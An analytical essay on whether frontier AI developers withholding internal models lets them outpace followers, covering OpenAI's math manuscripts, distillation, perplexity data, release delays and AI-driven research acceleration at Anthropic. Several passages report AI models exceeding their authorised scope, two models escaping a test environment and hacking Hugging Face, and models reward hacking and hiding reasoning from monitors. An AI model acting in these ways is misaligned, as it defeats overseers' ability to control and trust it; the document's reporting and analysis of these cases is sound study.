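OpenAI disclosed little about how its unreleased model produced 722 math manuscripts. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most came from one fixed procedure. The company told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI published its prompts and condensed summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten problems. One prompt simply told the model to solve the problem even if it was "open". Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

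If OpenAI's description is accurate, the procedure contains almost nothing worth copying. The skill must come from the model's training, which OpenAI did not describe. Its account of the Navier–Stokes project was more useful to competitors. OpenAI divided its agents into groups, gave different groups opposite versions of the question, and also started them on easier related problems. When one group solved an easier problem, OpenAI gave the solution to the others, and it later passed the most useful ideas between groups. A follower can try all of this with its own model, though the results will depend on that model's quality.

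#### Training data

The manuscripts carry an open-source licence, so a follower can train on them without the fake accounts that distilling Claude required. But they contain little text. If the average manuscript had 30,000 tokens, a generous guess, the collection would contain about 22 million, roughly half a percent of the 4 billion that Epoch AI estimates it takes to distil R1.

A finished proof is more instructive than a bare answer because it sets out every step of the argument, but it usually leaves out how the author found those steps. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took 1 million to 20 million tokens, so even at the lower figure the model wrote about 370 million tokens to solve the 372 problems. Most of that text would be false starts and checks that a student model could learn from, but OpenAI kept it private. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, the mathematician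 Terence Tao complained that AI companies rarely disclose failed approaches, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*.

The Lean proofs may be the most valuable part for training. They give a follower about 150 difficult statements that a computer has confirmed to be provable. The follower can have its own model attempt them and use Lean to check the attempts, so it doesn't need a stronger model to grade them. But reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if the model never succeeds, and human experts had failed for years to solve most of these problems. The follower could work around this by splitting the published proofs into shorter steps and using each as a separate exercise.

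#### Announcing a result without the proof

On 26 October, OpenAI disclosed even less about another result. It said its model had solved part of a further Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underpins modern particle physics, is mathematically sound. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Competitors learned the claimed answer and that the proof was very long, but they could not be sure the answer was right because the committee had yet to be convinced that the proof was correct. A mistaken announcement could lead followers to pursue something that doesn't work.

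Leaders seem unlikely to stop making such announcements. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes mathematical breakthroughs as an unusual form of marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic. When a group of leading mathematicians asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, OpenAI declined. A company will find it hard to show investors, customers and recruits how good its hidden model is without also informing followers.

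### Can spillovers offset a tenfold compute gap?

Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas can make up for having a tenth of a leader's computing power. It cites an economics paper in which a 10% rise in research spending by firms working on similar technology raised a firm's own market value by 2 to 3%, a useful gain but far less than tenfold. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. They would need fewer experiments if they could simply adopt the leaders' findings.

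Knowledge also passes from followers to leaders, who hire researchers from smaller laboratories and study followers' papers and models. Leaders may also learn from their customers. Buckmaster asked whether the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into OpenAI's Codex tool had helped to train its model. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It thinks it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but says it cannot rule this out. If leaders released less while followers kept publishing, a larger share of the knowledge passing between them would go to the leaders.

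A follower can keep a stable lag without cancelling the compute gap. It needs only enough spillover to cover the difference between the leader's progress and its own, which was 6 points a year in the earlier example. If the lag has stayed roughly constant, as Epoch AI finds, something has been covering that difference. But Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

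Past stability doesn't show how much of the spillover would remain if leaders withheld their models. DeepSeek's nine-month estimate implied a spillover strength of about 0.53 without distillation, but that includes what followers learn by using and testing released models. The strength would be lower if only leaks, job moves and announcements remained. An illustrative strength of 0.2 gave a lag of two years. If leaders also learned from followers, the lag in this model would be longer but would not grow indefinitely. For example, it would settle at about 26 months if that learning let leaders advance 16 points a year instead of 15.

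The model assumes that a follower can use whatever it learns, which is doubtful when the leader has ten times as much computing power. Epoch AI points out that some innovations, such as the Transformer (the design behind modern language models), bring larger gains when developers use more computing power for training. A follower might learn how a leader's new method works and still lack the computing power needed to benefit from it.

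## Which models have been withheld, for how long and why

How much followers lose depends on which models leaders withhold and for how long. Leaders have kept finished models from the public since at least 2022, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all did so in 2026.

| Model | Kind of withholding | Withheld from | Public release | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Internal | 2022 | March 2023 | About 6 months |
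| OpenAI's 2025 mathematics model | Internal, but announced | July 2025 | None as a separate product | Several months at least |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal, then partners from April | 24 February 2026 | The related Fable 5, on 9 June 2026 | 15 weeks, or more than 9 months so far |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Internal | By 15 July 2026 | None planned | Open-ended |
| GPT-6 Astra | Delayed release | August 2026 | September 2026 | About a month |
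| OpenAI's 2026 mathematics model | Internal, with results published | By early September 2026 | None by November 2026 | More than 2 months so far |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | September 2026 | None, but GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | 7 weeks until its successor |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Partners only | 30 September 2026 | October 2026 | Less than 5 weeks |

The starting dates for Model 2 and the two mathematics models are the earliest known to outsiders, so the companies may have had the models longer.

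OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. It launched ChatGPT in November 2022 with the weaker GPT-3.5, so the best model available to the public was already behind the best one that existed.

The mathematics model of 2025 never became a separate product, but four months later DeepSeek claimed the same Olympiad score for an open-weight model. A leader can keep a model internal forever, but followers are worse off only until a publicly available model reaches the same level of capability.

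On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI evidently never sold it. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the smaller new model, Sol, with GPT-6.1 Sol, but compares the new Astra with GPT-6 Astra, skipping a version. The public therefore waited at most seven weeks longer than planned, counting from the report, and then got a later model.

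Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September for a vetted group of cyber-security experts, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Google opened the model to developers and paying subscribers in October, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. Google had planned a Gemini 3.5 Pro but released Argon instead.

Model 2 looks more like a case of permanent withholding. Anthropic disclosed it on 14 August in its *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of both Model 2 and Mythos 5. The company had no plans to release Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic explained that it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release". But Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 heavily for coding, running agents and generating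 data. In *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 doubted that Model 2 would stay internal, since Anthropic had also said in April that it did not plan to release Mythos to the public.

### When did Mythos become public?

Anthropic's staff began using the first version of Mythos on 24 February, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Selected partners got access in April. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but its classifiers block more requests. Mythos 5 is still available by invitation only, according to the security blog ai.rud.is (2026).

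If Fable 5 counts as the release of Mythos, Anthropic held the model for 105 days. At the 14 ECI points a year that Epoch AI has measured, the frontier advances about 4 points in that time. A follower 8 points behind the public frontier would then have been about 12 points behind once withheld models are included. If Fable 5 does not count, Anthropic was still withholding Mythos at the end of November, after more than nine months. AI Futures Notes evidently counts this way, because its essay describes Mythos as unreleased four months after February, by which time Fable 5 had appeared.

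Which count is right depends on the skill, because Fable 5 ended the withholding of Mythos for most purposes but not for hacking. For most work, Fable 5 customers use the same trained model as partners with Mythos 5, and distillers can learn from its answers. American agencies say Moonshot did so on a large scale. The classifiers make a real difference in cyber security, and Z.ai gave up trying to distil Fable's hacking skills because of them.

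Even in hacking, Anthropic did not keep Mythos Preview's level of capability off the market. OpenAI put GPT-5.5, which AISI groups with Mythos Preview, on general sale in April. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview that same month, after using it for five to nine weeks. It later counted a five-month lag from the announcement, but the lag is six to seven months if counted from when Anthropic began using the model.

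### How far ahead are the internal models?

Outsiders cannot tell from the length of a delay how much better the withheld model is. Anthropic gave some figures for Model 2. It scored 162.79 on the AECI, the company's own capability index, compared with 161.29 for Mythos 5, according to 凤凰网. The newsletter writer thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, puts that difference at only about a month of progress. But on a test of whether models can do the work of Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 only 50.3%. thezvi suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not bother to give it a full set of general skills. If so, a general index understates how useful the model is to the company.

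OpenAI has published a different measure, which covers several years. In November 2026, shortly after the release of GPT-6.2, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed how well the company's models predict text after pre-training. OpenAI measures this by log-perplexity, which is the loss that a student model minimises in distillation, averaged over the tokens of a text. The text here is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports. A lower score is better. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, the score can be turned back into the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next token (strictly, the geometric mean):

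| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving major open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Microsoft was able to use OpenAI's test text and divides text into tokens in the same way, so its result is directly comparable with OpenAI's. It reported that MAI-2 was in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from the middle of 2026. The step from that base model to the model that began solving open problems is about 0.06, three quarters of the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Pachocki does not name the model that began solving open problems. If it is the one that wrote the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI was still withholding it in November.

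OpenAI's chart also includes a newer internal model. thezvi reads the chart as showing a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and then a further gap to the next internal model. So OpenAI already had a better model at almost the moment it released its best public one. Such direct evidence of the gap between the best public and internal models is rare.

However, the gap on the chart partly reflects the time it takes to turn a model into a product. Perplexity describes a model after pre-training, before the company has taught it to follow instructions, reason at length or refuse dangerous requests. A developer that keeps making new models will always have an unfinished one that predicts text better than anything it sells, so OpenAI may be withholding less than the chart suggests.

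Models with similar perplexity can also differ greatly in capability. The perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although reasoning models transformed what the company could sell in that time. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning does not improve the score. A company could therefore have an internal model that is years ahead without any sign of it on the chart.

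OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi is concerned that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokens were longer on average, each would be harder to predict, and the flat stretch after GPT-4 might hide some progress. The sample of code is also small, and the researcher Toby Ord worries that the chart's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Some of any text is unpredictable, which limits how low the score can go, and nobody knows that limit. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, small improvements in the score will go with larger gains in ability.

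For these reasons the series is good evidence that OpenAI had a better base model in November than the one it was selling, but it is not a reliable measure of how many months ahead that model was. The series does not cover Anthropic or Google, which had not published comparable figures.

### Why leaders hold models back

Developers that withheld models in 2026 most often cited the risk of misuse. Anthropic considered Mythos too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to partners who would use it to secure important software. On 28 May it announced "swift progress" on safeguards and planned a wide release within weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). Google said it restricted Argon because of hackers. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. All three companies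 later sold the models, or closely related versions, once they were satisfied with their safeguards. Withholding for fear of misuse therefore tends to be temporary, and developers can withhold only hacking or biology capabilities while selling the rest.

Loss of control is a harder problem, because filtering customers' requests does not help when the model itself exceeds its instructions. This risk was reportedly why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but keeping a model internal does not remove it. The Standard notes that two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that one of them was unreleased when OpenAI disclosed the incident in July. A company that took the danger seriously enough would also have to restrict its own use of the model, and would lose some of the research benefit expected under premise 3.

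Governments have also delayed releases. In June the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Mythos and Fable models, and it restricted GPT-5.6 in the same period. It has since set up a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models. AI Futures Notes says the order on Fable may have delayed internal use too, though not development, and raises the concern that laws requiring safety reports before release will widen the gap between internal and public models. The known government interventions have been short, and none has made a developer keep a model internal permanently.

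Protection from followers is the motive that matters most for the argument about fast following, but it has the least direct evidence. AI Futures Notes favours early release but says its biggest drawback is plausibly that it helps competitors, who can distil a public model or use it in their own research. thezvi lists the fear of accelerating others among the possible reasons for keeping Model 2 internal, but Anthropic has not given that reason. Anthropic has instead begun trying to block customers from using its public models for frontier AI research. If that works, a leader could earn revenue from public models while giving competitors less help.

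Another reason to withhold a model is scarce computing power. Chips used to serve customers are not available for experiments, and the largest models need the most chips. A leader might therefore keep an expensive model for its own researchers and sell a cheaper one, which customers may also prefer. thezvi points to the relatively low adoption of Fable 5 as a reason Anthropic might hold back a still more capable model, since a company gives up little by withholding a model few people would buy.

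### Why they release them anyway

Competition among the leaders has been the strongest force pushing them to release models. While OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook its public flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it on the Artificial Analysis index at a lower price per token, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra with token prices 20% below those of its predecessor. It scored 62, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2, 60 for Carbon and about 57 for GPT-6 Astra.

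That sequence shows what a single company risks by waiting, though it does not prove that competition forced the release. Google had sold Argon at half price until the end of November. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost, though IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that the two results did not cover exactly the same tasks. With three companies cutting prices and their models this close in quality, any of them could lose customers within weeks by keeping its best model internal.

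GPT-6.2 Astra is also the model that fits premise 2 least well. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it is OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. If Whitfill's argument is right, leaders will keep this kind of model for themselves. OpenAI instead expanded its monitoring, tightened its filters and released the model to anyone with a paid subscription. It may well have kept a better research model internal, but a follower with a subscription can now use a model that OpenAI itself considers a significant help in building AI.

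Anthropic has had shareholders to consider since it went public. Its chief executive called in September for the industry to "pace the frontier", but, as thezvi points out, the prospectus for its share sale states that this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". This suggests that Anthropic did not want investors to expect long delays, though it could still choose to delay a model.

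Outside use also has value, though much of it goes to people other than the developer. AI Futures Notes argues that wide release shows what a model can do, lets independent researchers study it, and gives society time to react before a more powerful one arrives. Releasing a model only to partners can provide some of these benefits. Early testers of Argon found a flaw in software used by hospitals around the world, and Google said other advanced models had missed it. AI Futures Notes still guesses that a release to partners misses most of the benefits. Its argument gives governments a reason to encourage wide release, but it is weaker evidence that companies will choose it, because they cannot charge for keeping the public well informed.

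### The debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In November 2026 Axios reported that staff at both companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to continue training new ones. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, according to Yeni Şafak's *Models seen as too powerful to release*. Many employees thought the unreleased models were too powerful to release safely. Some believed the problems could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop.

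They worried about two technical problems. Advanced models had learned to earn reinforcement learning rewards by cheating or getting around their restrictions. The models were also hiding their reasoning or giving explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than their developers "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a policy of internal-only models. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that a model is not safe merely because it stays inside the company, and that Anthropic might delay its work or releases at its own expense, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases.

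Business Today adds that the companies were considering a compromise in which they would offer advanced models only through particular business, scientific and mathematical applications. Whitfill similarly suggested that leaders might sell narrow models or only their models' outputs. A follower could still collect outputs from such an application, but only on the subjects it covered, and the company could monitor a few specialist customers much more closely than the general public.

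The Axios report is the best evidence that developers might withhold models permanently, but it describes what employees discuss rather than what executives have decided. Alarmed employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, and some of these sources feared that their leaders would put profit first, which would mean more releases. Business Today, summarising Axios, called the internal models "far more capable" than the public ones. That seems inconsistent with the small lead Anthropic reported for Model 2 in August, but the companies may have made large gains since then. An Anthropic mathematician had reportedly used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

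### Withholding with and without a pause

A leader that keeps a model internal can pull further ahead if it continues its research, which supports the argument that fast following will end. If it also stops its research, followers get time to catch up, so withholding the model doesn't support that argument.

Anthropic's staff used Mythos and Model 2 before any customer could, and Axios reported in August that the company was not slowing its development broadly. In some other cases, developers did interrupt their work. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that in August it paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic said that month that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, and Business Today reports that it delayed the pre-training of a recent model to improve security.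 By 25 September OpenAI had announced a wider pause, covering training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Associated Press.

The catch-up model shows how much this difference matters. In the earlier example, the frontier moves 15 points a year and the follower has settled 7.5 points behind. If all the leaders stop releasing models for eight weeks, the follower keeps learning from what is already public and narrows the gap with the public frontier to 5.3 points. That is also the true gap if the leaders have stopped their research too. If they have carried on, they have gained another 2.3 points in private, and the true gap is 7.6.

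Outsiders see only the public frontier, so they could not tell whether the leaders' advantage had shrunk by almost a third or grown slightly. In this example, eight weeks of pure withholding helps the leaders very little, because the follower has yet to absorb most of the knowledge in the released models.

The real pauses were much smaller than the one in the example. They covered some kinds of training at some companies, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eight weeks after announcing its September pause. If every leader had stopped all work for two weeks, the follower's lag would have shrunk by about two weeks, so the partial pauses of August must have had less effect. An analyst known as ChrisGPT told Axios that if everyone but Anthropic held back, Anthropic would most likely be the first to build human-level AI. A pause by one leader mostly helps the other leaders, and followers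 gain from it only if the whole frontier slows down.

### Delay or permanent withholding?

As of November 2026, leading developers have permanently kept some models internal, including GPT-6.1 Astra and perhaps Model 2, but they have usually put a similar level of capability on sale within weeks or months. These delays have not grown steadily longer. GPT-4's was about six months, Mythos's was three and a half months if Fable 5 counts, and Argon's was less than five weeks. A stable delay adds to the true lag only once. The lag would keep growing only if leaders held back each new level of capability for longer than the last.

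This record is biased because it includes only disclosed models. Anthropic revealed Model 2 in a risk report, about a month after the period the report covers, and OpenAI revealed its mathematics models because it wanted credit for their results. A developer that planned to keep a model secret for years would not disclose it in either way. The debate that Axios reported and the internal model on OpenAI's chart both suggest that the next delays could be longer.

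OpenAI had its 2026 mathematics model by the beginning of September, so in March 2027 it will have held the model for as long as it held GPT-4 before release. If customers still cannot buy a model as good at mathematics from any developer by then, leading developers will have kept a level of capability to themselves for longer than in any earlier case whose length is known.

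## Whether withheld models speed research enough to pull away

Premise 3 is that withheld models will speed up their owners' research. This helps a leader pull away only to the extent that its internal model speeds up research more than the models its followers can use. If an internal model doubles the speed of research at OpenAI while a model on general sale doubles it at DeepSeek, OpenAI gains no relative advantage in speed from withholding its model.

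### How large the difference in uplift is

Epoch AI makes a similar point about efficiency. If an improvement helps both sides equally, a tenfold gap in computing power stays tenfold. Epoch adds that leaders can run more copies of the best AI systems, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. That advantage comes from having more chips, so a leader would keep it even if it sold every model on the day it finished training. Withholding a model adds only the advantage of using a better model than competitors can.

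The evidence on how much more a withheld model helps staff comes from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models and spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double the figure staff had given a few months earlier for Mythos 5. By then, the public could buy Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5. If the polls are right, the withheld model gave staff twice the benefit they could have had from a model on sale.

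Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's own research had also shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

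METR has run experiments that time software developers on tasks with and without AI, but a growing number of developers refuse to take part because they do not want to work without it. In February METR (2026) reported that this probably biased its estimate of the speed-up downwards. It had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but it could not say by how much.

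Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, started instead from the amount of code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated that if the code's quality and wordiness had not changed, coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's total output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and his assumption is a large one, since a model can write much more code than a person would for the same task.

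### How better models could speed up research

The feedback claim is that better AI speeds up research, which in turn produces better AI. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, whom thezvi quotes, says that clever ideas improve the models, and better models are better at coming up with clever ideas. The main effect working against this loop is that ideas get harder to find. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on which effect is stronger.

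Researchers summarise the balance in a number called r, the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Software efficiency here means how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. As a formula,

software efficiency = (total research to date)^r

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When software efficiency doubles, the developer can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The next doubling takes more research than the last, but more researchers are working on it. Combining the two effects gives

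time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is exactly 1, the effects cancel and every doubling takes equally long. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the one before:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 8.5 months |
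| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6.0 months | 4.2 months |

If r is 2, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 41 months. Physical limits would prevent this, but progress could still be very fast before it reached them.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the best-known case that this could happen in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. They argued from the history of algorithmic progress that the feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of research, even without additional chips. Training a new model also takes months, and testing ideas takes a lot of computing power, but they thought developers might find ways around both obstacles.

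Eth and Davidson's argument depends on AI replacing human researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites their paper among studies finding that past algorithmic progress would not accelerate without the additional feedback from AI taking over research. While people still do part of the work, doubling software efficiency does not double the whole research effort, so an r above 1 is not enough for progress to accelerate.

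### What partial automation can achieve

Anthropic tracks how far it has got with what it calls its R&D Automation Index. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Suppose for a moment that this meant 26% of the working time, and that the work Claude led now took no time at all. The remaining 74% would take as long as before, so

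speed-up = 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

Even if a quarter of the job became instant, the whole job would be only 1.35 times as fast, a limit known in computer engineering as Amdahl's law. To double the speed of research by this route alone, a company would have to eliminate half the working time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic says it has met a textbook case of Amdahl's law, because Claude writes code so quickly that human review has become the slow step.

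However, the index does not measure a share of time, so 1.35 is not an estimate of Anthropic's actual speed-up, which could be higher or lower. Supervising the work Claude leads takes people time, but Claude also helps with much of the work that people lead. Some of the work it leads may be extra experiments that nobody would have run otherwise, which would raise the index without freeing anyone's time. Anthropic also acknowledges using its own models to make the ratings.

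According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the analyst Benjamin Todd extrapolated the company's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His projection extends a published rise that covers only six months, and the remaining tasks are presumably harder to automate.

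### The compute objection

The most common reply to Eth and Davidson is that researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments. A new training method may work in a small model and fail in a large one, and researchers have to test it to find out. Epoch AI notes that AI companies spend most of their computing power on experiments. If a company gets ten times as many researchers but no more chips, each can run only a tenth as many experiments.

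How much this matters depends on whether good ideas can substitute for experiments. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple economic model in which labour and experiment compute are equally important:

pace of software progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same chips, four times as much labour doubles the pace of research, and a hundred times as much multiplies it by ten. If labour substitutes for compute less well than this formula assumes, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing.

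Cotra, who works at METR but not on its Anthropic study, uses the formula in reverse to estimate how much AI must be helping if it has doubled the pace of capability progress. Capability depends on both software and training compute, so if training compute grows no faster than before, software progress must speed up by more than a factor of two, perhaps by two and a half to three. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three and squares it, which gives a labour speed-up of four to nine. Sustaining the new pace takes more and more labour as easy ideas run out, so she guesses that the figure is now about ten. This is close to the twelvefold productivity that Anthropic's staff reported, so the polls may be more plausible than they seem.

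Under the same formula, the withheld model gives a smaller advantage in research speed than in labour. A twelvefold gain in labour speeds up software research by a factor of 3.5, and a sixfold gain, the implied figure for Mythos 5, speeds it up by a factor of 2.4. A developer limited to a model of that class would therefore get most of the acceleration. Research with the internal model would be only about 1.4 times as fast as that developer's, and the difference would be smaller if experiments limit progress more severely than the formula assumes.

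None of this helps followers much if they lack chips. Under the formula, a follower with as much labour as the leader but a tenth of its experiment compute does software research at about a third of the speed, whatever models the two use. The compute objection therefore weakens the case that withheld models will decide the race and supports Epoch AI's view that computing power will decide it.

### The follower in *AI 2027*

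*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the group behind AI Futures Notes, takes the argument for withholding almost to its conclusion. The leading developer, a fictional American company called OpenBrain, uses its newest systems to automate research, while the public gets weaker models months later. According to AI Futures Notes' summary, the system Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a successor, Agent-5, which is superintelligent by December. Only the company and a few senior officials see most of this happen.

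The fictional Chinese follower, DeepCent, nevertheless stays within months of OpenBrain. Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, a model OpenBrain has kept internal, and the Chinese government gathers much of the country's computing power into a single project. Withholding does not end following even in a story built around rapid self-improvement, because DeepCent relies on stolen weights rather than on studying OpenBrain's products. A lag of a few months is still a large handicap, since OpenBrain's systems improve so much in that time. The scenario is a forecast told as a story, so it is not evidence that any of this will happen.

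### Why the gap can double while the lag hardly moves

In the catch-up model, a faster leader can widen the gap in points much more than the lag in months. Suppose that all spillover stops (k = 0) and that automation doubles the leader's pace from 15 to 30 points a year. The follower starts six months, or 7.5 points, behind and adds 9 points a year through its own research. After one year, the gap is 28.5 points and the lag is 11.4 months, compared with 13.5 points and 10.8 months if the leader had not sped up.

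They differ because the lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The follower needs ten months to cover the 7.5 points it trailed by when the acceleration began, and the leader covered those points at its old pace. For those ten months, the lag therefore grows from six months to ten, as it would have without the acceleration, however fast the leader is now moving. The leader's new speed affects the lag only in the last two months of the year. Even an instant leap to superintelligence could not have pushed the lag above 12 months by the end of the year.

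The table adds cases in which the follower's research also speeds up, whether through its own models or older public ones:

| Leader's pace (points a year) | Follower's pace | Gap after 1 year | Lag after 1 year | Gap after 2 years | Lag after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9 | 13.5 points | 10.8 months | 19.5 points | 15.6 months |
| 30 | 9 | 28.5 points | 11.4 months | 49.5 points | 19.8 months |
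| 30 | 13.5 | 24 points | 9.6 months | 40.5 points | 16.2 months |
| 30 | 18 | 19.5 points | 7.8 months | 31.5 points | 12.6 months |

A speedup that both developers share can widen the capability gap while shortening the time lag. In the last row, both have doubled their pace. The gap grows faster than it would without automation, because doubling 15 adds more points than doubling 9. But the lag is shorter than in the first row, because the follower is moving twice as fast and reaches the leader's earlier capability level sooner.

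If the feedback loop compounds, the gap in points and the lag in months diverge even more. Suppose the leader's pace starts at 15 points a year and doubles every year, while the follower's stays at 9. The gap reaches 20 points after one year, 54 after two and 132 after three, while the lag reaches 11, 17 and 25 months. The lag can never grow by more than one month per month, so a government that tracked only the lag could fail to notice for a long time that the leader was pulling away.

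The lag is still the right measure for defenders preparing for a dangerous hacking skill to spread, but the gap probably matters more for military or commercial competition between the leader and the follower.

### Has AI doubled the pace at Anthropic?

Anthropic has set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra, the company would cross it if it observed or expected capability progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and if automation could plausibly explain the increase. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it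 also called exceeding two "plausible".

Later estimates were closer to the threshold. According to thezvi, the technical documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in September estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the documentation for Haiku 5.5 estimated 1.7 times. The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale then warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic's earlier finding that the pace had not doubled is therefore out of date.

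METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study of the question. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It also estimated that scores on Anthropic's index, the AECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

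METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR said the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Based on METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, Cotra thinks the company has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration too.

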